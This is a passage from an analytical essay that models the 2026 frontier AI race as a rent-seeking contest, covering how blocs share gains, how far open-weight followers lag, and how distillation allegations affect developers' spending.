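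The formula assumes that all blocs use the same rule for sharing the prize. *Rent-seeking with non-identical sharing rules* (1991) concludes that no equilibrium exists when one group shares the prize purely according to effort and another shares it equally. Later work by Ueda, also summarised by Simeonov, allows a group to drop out. If the firms in one bloc keep what they win, they spend 0.75V competing among themselves even with no foreign rival. The firms in the other bloc then have a reason to compete only if more than two-thirds of their own bloc's prize is shared according to effort. A government could therefore take its own developers out of the race by making them share most of their gains equally while the other government did not.

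The low totals in the table probably overstate how much sharing would reduce effort. Sheremeta describes experiments in which two groups of four people competed and spent up to five times the predicted amount, with very little free-riding. People competing individually also overspend, by a median of 72% across 30 experiments, but less than people in groups do. As the theory predicts, participants spent more when their reward depended on their own effort, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. It is unknown whether company boards free-ride more than laboratory volunteers.

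### Who keeps the gains in the United States

A bloc could share its winnings through taxes, but an ordinary profit tax does little to change a developer's effort. If the government takes 20% of profits and lets firms deduct all their costs, it takes a fifth of the prize but also bears a fifth of the spending, so the best amount to spend stays the same. A 20% levy on the winnings alone would reduce total effort to 0.7V in the eight-firm example with a = 1. If the government then divided the money among all four developers in the winning bloc, total effort would be 0.73V. Of these policies, only the last gives a developer a reason to welcome a domestic rival's win.

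Government shareholdings have been under discussion since at least June 2026, when CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* described early talks about firms voluntarily giving up shares. In July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government, which SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* values at nearly $43 billion. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every major American developer to put 5% into a public fund. No other company had said whether it would take part, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

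Such a fund would mainly change the government's incentives. With 5% of every developer, the government would gain about equally whichever American firm won, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI. The fund would not turn the developers into a group that shares its prize, because the returns would go to households, and OpenAI would gain nothing from a win by Anthropic. It would not reduce effort much either, since the remaining shareholders would bear 95% of future costs and receive 95% of future gains.

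The closest precedent for a government stake in AI companies is Intel. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, writes that the US government took nearly 10% of the chip maker in 2025 with no seats on the board, which gave it gains without control. He also reports that critics worry the government would be both shareholder and regulator of the AI companies.

Anthropic had not joined the talks about shares. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, the company proposed a "digital dividend" for Americans, funded by taxes on AI companies. This too would send the money to households rather than to rival developers.

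Government contracts come closer to sharing among developers. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But these sums are tiny compared with the prize, and a government can drop one developer while keeping the others, as the US government did when it later blacklisted Anthropic.

Export controls are the clearest case of a benefit that every member of a bloc gets in full. The November 2026 limits on remote access to advanced chips made it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, which helped every American developer, whether or not it had asked for the limits. The government can also use its powers against members of its own bloc. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model in June at the administration's request, around the time of the order that restricted foreign access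 to Anthropic's models.

The developers also share some information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and American developers have since begun to cooperate against copying. But they keep their training methods from one another, and those methods are worth far more in the race than the information they share.

On this evidence, an American developer that won would keep nearly all the profit and share only the policy and security benefits. That puts American developers near the top of the table, closer to separate contestants than to a single one. There is much less public evidence on how China's developers would share their gains. Alibaba's holding in Moonshot is one sign of sharing, but it links only two firms in the bloc.

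### Parties that straddle blocs

Some parties have ties to more than one bloc. Placing them correctly matters only if members share gains. Suppose a ninth firm, equal to the others, joins the eight-firm example:

| The ninth firm | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins one of the two blocs | 0.89V | 0.5V | 0.11V |
| Forms a third bloc alone | 0.89V | 0.56V | 0.22V |

When bloc members share their winnings equally, total effort is twice as high if a firm stands alone as it is if that firm joins a bloc. The lone firm wins 78% of the time because it is the only one that keeps everything it wins. If every firm keeps its own winnings, the firms' nationalities make no difference to total effort.

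Google DeepMind belongs in the American bloc because its American parent sets its budget and keeps its profits. Britain benefits from its salaries and some of its taxes, and British law applies to its London staff, but counting it as a British contestant would add a bloc that has no decision-maker of its own.

**Gulf investors** share in the contestants' success but don't choose how much effort any of them makes. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and xAI give Abu Dhabi a reason to want an American win. The United Arab Emirates has also agreed to host data centres for OpenAI, which gives it some control over an input, although Washington licenses the chips that go into them. Saudi Arabia also has money in the Chinese bloc. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a venture fund belonging to Aramco had invested in Zhipu. An investor with equal stakes in both blocs doesn't mind which one wins and would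 prefer both to spend less.

**Mistral** fits neither bloc. It makes its own decisions, and France and the European Union would gain more from its success than the United States would. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, became its largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral still depends on American chips, which gives Washington partial control over its inputs but no comparable share in its success. If Mistral reached the frontier, it would be the ninth firm in the table's second row.

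**Chip makers** that sell to both sides earn more when total effort rises, whoever wins, so they want the opposite of what a two-sided investor wants. In the eight-firm example, they would do best if each developer kept its own winnings. They aren't contestants, for the same reasons Nvidia isn't. Governments tie them to a bloc by licensing their exports, and an export ban can limit a supplier to one bloc without changing who owns it.

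### When firms and states want different prizes

All of these calculations use a single V, but states and developers value winning differently. Multiplying one V by a sharing rule can't represent that difference.

The model needs at least two prizes. Let P be the profit that goes to the winning firm, and B the benefit that each firm in the winning bloc gets, such as protection from foreign competitors. A firm's extra dollar raises its own chance of getting P and its bloc's chance of winning, so total effort becomes

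P(1 − 1/n) + B(1 − 1/G)

With eight firms in two blocs, a private prize P of $1 trillion and a shared benefit B of $200 billion for each firm in the winning bloc give a total of $975 billion. The private prize accounts for $875 billion of this and the shared benefit for only $100 billion, although the four firms in the winning bloc would receive $800 billion in shared benefits.

The formula does not include the value a state places on winning. A government might value winning at $5 trillion, but its developers will spend nothing extra unless it pays them to, and the effect depends heavily on how it pays. If each government promises a $200 billion contract to the winning firm, provided the firm is one of its own, P rises and total effort goes up by $175 billion. If each promises $200 billion to every firm in its bloc if the bloc wins, B rises and effort goes up by only $100 billion, while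 the winning government pays four times as much.

Governments could also spend directly on their blocs' effort. If two states that each valued winning at $5 trillion pushed total spending to $2.5 trillion, a firm's first dollar of its own money would return only 44 cents, counting both P and B, so the firms would leave all the spending to their governments. But private investors still pay for most frontier training. Either the two governments value winning at much less than $5 trillion, or they can't turn money into AI progress as cheaply as the developers can. A count that includes states should therefore start from their spending, because public statements about the importance of winning are a poor guide to how much they spend.

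## Open-weight followers

Epoch AI notes that nearly all of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed. Four of the ten developers within a year of the frontier in August 2026 were Chinese. Any count of contestants therefore depends on whether a developer that trails the leaders and publishes its weights is trying to win the race.

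### Why a developer gives its weights away

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, keep their data private, and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular job). People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives the example of Sea-Lion V4, a model for South-East Asian languages that a team in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. The developer usually keeps its training data and methods private, so rivals get only the finished model.

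The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall open weights that others have copied, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government.) If a follower goes bankrupt, it stops being a contestant, but its last model stays available.

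Giving a model away costs a follower less than it would cost a leader, because few customers will pay a high price for a model that isn't the best. The follower can still charge for running the model, for fine-tuning it and for products that use it. Moonshot requires very large operators of its latest model to sign a separate agreement, and CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) gives a reported threshold of $20 million in annual revenue. Tencent sells DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models alongside its own. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* interprets this as a plan to earn more from cloud computing and WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, than from the model itself.

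A developer short of chips has another reason to release weights, since other companies can then serve the model on their own chips. DeepSeek limited free use of its service from 16 November because it lacked chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

These reasons get weaker as a developer nears the frontier and has more to sell. In August 2026, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would have been a first for its top series of models. Three months later it offered Qwen4-Max by subscription only and announced no plan to release its weights.

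Governments could also end open-weight releases. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to make developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, but the ministry would have an approval system that it could tighten later.

### The leading followers in late 2026

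Several developers released or announced models in October and November:

| Developer | Latest model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Released on 4 November |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (October version) | Released |
| Tencent | Hy4 (4 November) | Promised, with no date |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (5 November) | Released |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Released in November |
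| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max Preview (November) | No plan announced |

Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3 earlier in the year, is also among the leading followers. The group is not entirely Chinese because it includes Mistral, whose release PYMNTS covers in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model. Moonshot reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 of 37 tests. But CafeF had found no independent tests of the Moonshot, Tencent or Baidu models by early November, so all the measured lags are for earlier models. Tencent acknowledged a large gap between Hy4 and the best closed models.

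### How far behind they are

Epoch AI has published three averages based on its capabilities index, the ECI. UK AISI measured the lag on cybersecurity tasks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests individual Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag using nine benchmarks in five areas.

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
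| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro overall | CAISI | 8 months |

For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, it re-estimated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data. An open model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

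That rule is generous. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. The average capability gap was 8 ECI points. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months, which is closer to the six-month lag.

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models is stricter, because it treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. It also leaves out Meta, whose Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

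### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind the frontier range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The model matched one five months older on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, and it matched GPT-5, which was eight months older, on CAISI's full set of benchmarks.

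CAISI's set includes held-out tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. On one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. (Part of this contrast arises because GPQA-Diamond has become too easy to separate the best models.)

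The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks, with scores mostly from Epoch AI's data hub. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Public tests therefore understate the gap by almost a factor of two, probably because developers tune models to benchmarks, a problem Epoch AI warns about.

But the private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the private tests, which could inflate their models' scores.

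The estimated lag also depends on the method of matching. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two older leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, that falls between those of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Matching Kimi K3 to the stronger of the two gives a lag of 4.4 months, and matching it to the weaker gives 5.3. Fitting a trend line through each country's best models gives 6.1 months.

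A fitted trend uses more data than a comparison with one or two models, but it can miss a sudden improvement. If Kimi K3 broke with the earlier Chinese trend, the 6.1-month estimate of the lag is too high. scaling01 also compared models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives a lot of weight to coding and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). On that index, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

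All these estimates use release dates, but a contest model should use the dates when developers finish their models. Leaders often hold a model back for safety testing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If a leader holds its models back for four months and a follower for one, a four-month lag between releases is a seven-month lag between finished models.

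Cloutier and colleagues point out that these delays are not new, so the delays alone don't explain why the lag between releases would shrink. But they do make the leaders' real position stronger than a list of released models suggests.

### Can a follower win?

A follower can win if the leader has bad luck or the follower has good luck. Suppose the first developer to reach some very high level of capability wins. The leader's expected arrival date is L months before the follower's, but both dates are uncertain. If they are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of σ months, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. The follower then arrives first with probability

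Φ(−L/(σ√2))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability of a draw below a given value.

| Expected lag (L) | σ = 2 months | σ = 6 months | σ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 32% | 41% |
| 8 months | 0.2% | 17% | 32% |
| 11 months | Less than 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

A follower four months behind has a real chance if arrival dates could easily shift by half a year, but a poor one if they are predictable to within a couple of months. Its chance is larger when the finish is far off, because there is more time for things to go wrong.

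L should be the follower's expected delay in reaching a level the leader has not yet reached. Most published lags instead measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01's trends imply that Chinese developers will match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The forecast has a wide range, roughly nine to 14 months, but it suggests that a lag of four months is optimistic for the follower.

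Assuming that the leader's and follower's dates are independent is also a strong assumption. A problem that is harder than expected delays everyone, and followers learn from what leaders release, so a late leader tends to mean a late follower. If the two dates have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With L = 4 and σ = 6, raising ρ from 0 to 0.75 lowers the follower's chance of arriving first from 32% to 17%. The chance is zero for a developer that can only reproduce what others have already done.

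Having several followers, however, raises the chance that one of them wins. With one leader and three independent followers, each four months behind, the chance that at least one follower arrives first is 55% at σ = 6 and 18% at σ = 2. Excluding every follower because each is unlikely to win could therefore exclude the group most likely to contain the winner.

### Three ways to model a follower

Even a follower with no chance of winning can affect what the leaders spend. Two equal leaders in a lottery contest spend 0.25V each, which is the baseline for comparing the follower's possible roles.

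**A handicapped contestant** competes for the same prize at a higher unit cost, like the foreign follower in the export-control example, whose unit costs were 1.5 times the leaders'. Adding this follower to a race between two leaders hardly changes what each leader spends. But a lone leader, which would spend almost nothing in this model without a rival, would spend 0.24V against this follower.

A seller of a cheap product changes the prize without trying to win it. In the earlier example, the winner earns $100 billion and the runner-up $30 billion, so the prize is the $70 billion difference. Each of the two leaders spends a quarter of that, or $17.5 billion. If a free model takes $20 billion from the winner's earnings and nothing from the runner-up's, the prize falls to $50 billion and each leader spends $12.5 billion.

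But the free model may hurt the runner-up more, because the runner-up's product is the closer substitute. If the $20 billion comes from the runner-up instead, the prize grows to $90 billion and each leader spends $22.5 billion. A cheap follower can therefore make the leaders spend more on the race by making second place less profitable.

**A supplier** lowers other developers' cost of entry. In the entry model, an entry cost of 0.25V leaves room for two contestants. If newcomers can start from downloaded weights and the entry cost falls by three-quarters, to 0.0625V, there is room for four. Each then spends 0.19V on competing, for a total of 0.75V. A saving this large is doubtful at the frontier, because a newcomer that downloads a follower's model starts several months behind and still needs the chips to get ahead.

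| The follower's role | Each leader spends | All contestants spend |
|---|---|---|
| No follower | 0.25V | 0.5V |
| Handicapped contestant | 0.245V | 0.61V |
| Seller that hurts the winner | 0.18V | 0.36V |
| Seller that hurts the runner-up | 0.32V | 0.64V |
| Supplier to new contestants | 0.19V | 0.75V |

(V is the original prize throughout, and the totals exclude entry costs.)

### What prices and use show

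A developer could play all three roles, but evidence on prices and use can show which matters most. If followers mainly shrink the prize, leaders should cut prices or lose customers after a strong open release, especially for work that the open model does well. If followers mainly supply newcomers, developers that started from their weights should begin to appear near the frontier. If followers are contestants, they should be investing in larger training runs, and leaders should speed up when followers get close.

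Open models are much cheaper than the leaders' flagship models. OhmyNews reports that a million output tokens cost $14 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about $2.50 from Tencent's Hy4 and $0.60 from DeepSeek. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The cost difference is smaller when the leader's model has similar ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored almost as well overall. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. OpenAI was therefore already selling a comparable model at a similar price, which limits how much of the prize DeepSeek could take by charging less.

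Open models also have many users. OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many developers, handled 119.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to People's Daily. In the third week of November, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. OhmyNews reports that they accounted for 89% of the top ten's tokens, with DeepSeek alone at 53.5%.

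However, share of tokens is a poor guide to share of revenue. If the Chinese models all charged DeepSeek's $0.60 and the others all charged GPT-5.2's $14, the Chinese models' 89% of tokens would bring in only about a quarter of the money. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than companies with long contracts. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in a summer when open models were doing unusually well. Followers may have slowed that growth, but they have clearly not destroyed the leaders' business.

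The argument that followers supply new contestants is even weaker. Typical products of open weights include the Singaporean language model and industrial systems such as the one that BOE, a Chinese screen maker, uses to catch defects in its factories. These projects use frontier research but don't add a developer to the race.

DeepSeek behaves more like a contestant. OhmyNews reports that it raised over 50 billion yuan in June and about 100 billion in October, and that the largest part will pay for its own gigawatt-scale data centre. That is a lot to spend on a product it gives away unless it hopes to reach the frontier. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed also fits a developer that wants to keep the gains from its models for itself. Tencent looks more like a seller, since it earns money whether customers choose its own model or someone else's.

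### Are followers closing the gap?

The view that open-weight followers count as contestants in the frontier race gained ground in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks AI models. UK AISI also found that the open-weight lag on cyber tasks had shrunk to between four and seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

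Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. They conclude that this time halves with each era.

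The halving depends partly on their choice of Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did better on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it, so measured against GPT-5.2 the lag fell from 8.5 months by about 30% rather than half. By the time an open model matches the first model of an era, the leaders have released newer ones. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may have scored higher on their tests.

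By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for the ECI never cross, because on that index the American frontier is improving at least as fast as the Chinese one. On Artificial Analysis's index, the trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but scaling01 considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness, not of general capability. Chinese models have also trailed in independent tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a November test of professional work in fields such as finance and law, CafeF reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1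 Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%.

Tools can narrow the gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search the web and run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6, according to OhmyNews. Followers may therefore be close to the leaders on some work that customers pay for, but well behind on the reasoning needed to advance the frontier.

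Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in months. If the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays eight points behind is fewer months behind, even though the gap in points hasn't changed. Measuring the lag by matching a follower to older frontier models also leaves out any later advance that no follower has matched yet. For example, UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models from November 2025 and February 2026, which predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen.

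The average gap was about seven ECI points up to October 2025 and eight in early 2026. The earlier figure has a 90% interval of 0 to 14, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. The best reading of the general index is that the gap is steady, though followers are gaining in coding and some cyber tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 174 in November, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 166 to keep the gap at eight points. That is almost nine points more than Moonshot's best score in August.

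## Distillers

Followers that stay about eight points behind a moving frontier are improving as fast as the leaders, with far less computing power. They may be doing this by training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A developer that does this may score well without being able to get ahead, so a count based on scores could include developers with no chance of winning.

### Teachers and students

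In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, learns to reproduce a stronger model's answers to many questions. The stronger model is called the teacher. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns how to work towards a solution. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from its own successes.

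"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original 2015 method trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Customers of Claude or GPT see only the words the model picked, so a rival has less to learn from than the model's owner does.

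Owners routinely distil their own models to sell smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also learn from someone else's model with permission. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which trained its model Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and the disputes of 2026 are about developers that allegedly used the answers that way anyway.

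Distillation concerns where a developer's training data comes from, and open weights concern what it publishes. All four combinations exist:

| | Weights released | Weights kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from a stronger model | DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (2025) |
| Had no stronger teacher | OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) |

Each model in the top row learned from another model by its own developer. In-house distillation does not increase n, because one owner sets both budgets. The examples in the bottom row are old because few recent models were trained without any output from another model. Lambert calls such "synthetic data" arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models from day to day.

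### The allegations and the replies

Most of the evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from the companies that say they are its victims. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI also claimed in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation.

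Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, all Chinese developers. The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within a day. Google had described similar attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security.

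The US government then made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models, according to Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (2026). *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

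In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.AI). The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy.

Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates would still be wrong.

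They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July.

| Accuser | What it observed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accounts and code that it connects to DeepSeek employees | That DeepSeek uses the answers to train its next models |
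| Anthropic | 16 million exchanges and what they were about | Which developers sent them, and that the developers' progress depends on them "in significant part" |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges | That distillation is the core of six companies' strategy |

Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse the accused developers' models would be without the copied answers, which is what matters most for counting contestants. Anthropic called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. The agencies use the word "core" partly because of the scale of the traffic. Heavy traffic shows that a company finds copying worthwhile, but not how well the company would do without it.

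DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not reply to Fox News. Lawfare reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese developers, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

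Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. The Straits Times carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

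According to Reuters, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much a student learns

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its confident style, and they improved little on tests of factual knowledge and problem-solving that the training examples had not covered.

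Distilling a teacher's reasoning has worked much better. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, the set of science questions:

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
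| Student with 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability in mathematics but scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The 2023 result still holds in part, since a narrow skill is much easier to copy than broad knowledge.

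Estimates across many tasks are rougher. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods behind it, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as an upper bound. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini version probably has several times fewer parameters. (It does noticeably worse on some other tests.)

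Epoch AI tentatively concludes that such savings from distillation narrow a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The volumes Anthropic reported are large enough to matter for at least two of the three developers. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's equivalent training set. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but on the same assumption they contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models to reason. A small, well-chosen set can teach a great deal to a model that can't yet reason, but by 2026 DeepSeek's models had been reasoning for a year, so they probably had less to gain.

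Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, is the strongest reason to doubt that copying explains most of the followers' progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the largest gains now come from this stage. Copied answers give a model a useful start, but DeepSeek's R1 paper had already shown that a model could learn to reason without them, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. Beren is a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other companies' models, and so knows the method at first hand but has an interest in defending it.

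Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* attributes distillation to a shortage of good data. American developers pay specialist companies for expert answers, and China has no comparable industry. The article predicts that independent laboratories such as Moonshot depend on distillation more than those inside large technology companies, which have data of their own. After it appeared, the US agencies added Alibaba, a large technology company, to the accused. This weakens the distinction, but it doesn't show that Alibaba depends on distillation as heavily as the independent laboratories do.

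Distillation probably saves followers a lot of time and money in catching up, but much less in getting ahead. A model of the race has to treat these two kinds of progress differently.

### A lottery contest with copying

A simple model doesn't distinguish between them. A leader spends x and has a score of x. A distiller spends y and has a score of y + βx, where β (beta) is the share of the leader's effort that it gets for free. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined score, S = (1 + β)x + y. The two stopping conditions are

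Leader: Vy/S² = 1

Distiller: Vx/S² = 1

Both can hold only if x = y. Then S is (2 + β)x, and each contestant spends V/(2 + β)².

| β | Each spends | Both spend | Distiller's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25V | 0.5V | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.20V | 0.40V | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.16V | 0.32V | 60% |
| 1 | 0.11V | 0.22V | 67% |

Copying lowers both sides' spending. The leader spends less because part of every dollar helps its rival, and the distiller spends less because it gets part of its score without paying for it. At β = 0.5, total spending falls from 0.5V to 0.32V, which is what about 1.5 independent contestants would spend. Adding a third independent contestant would raise the total to 0.67V.

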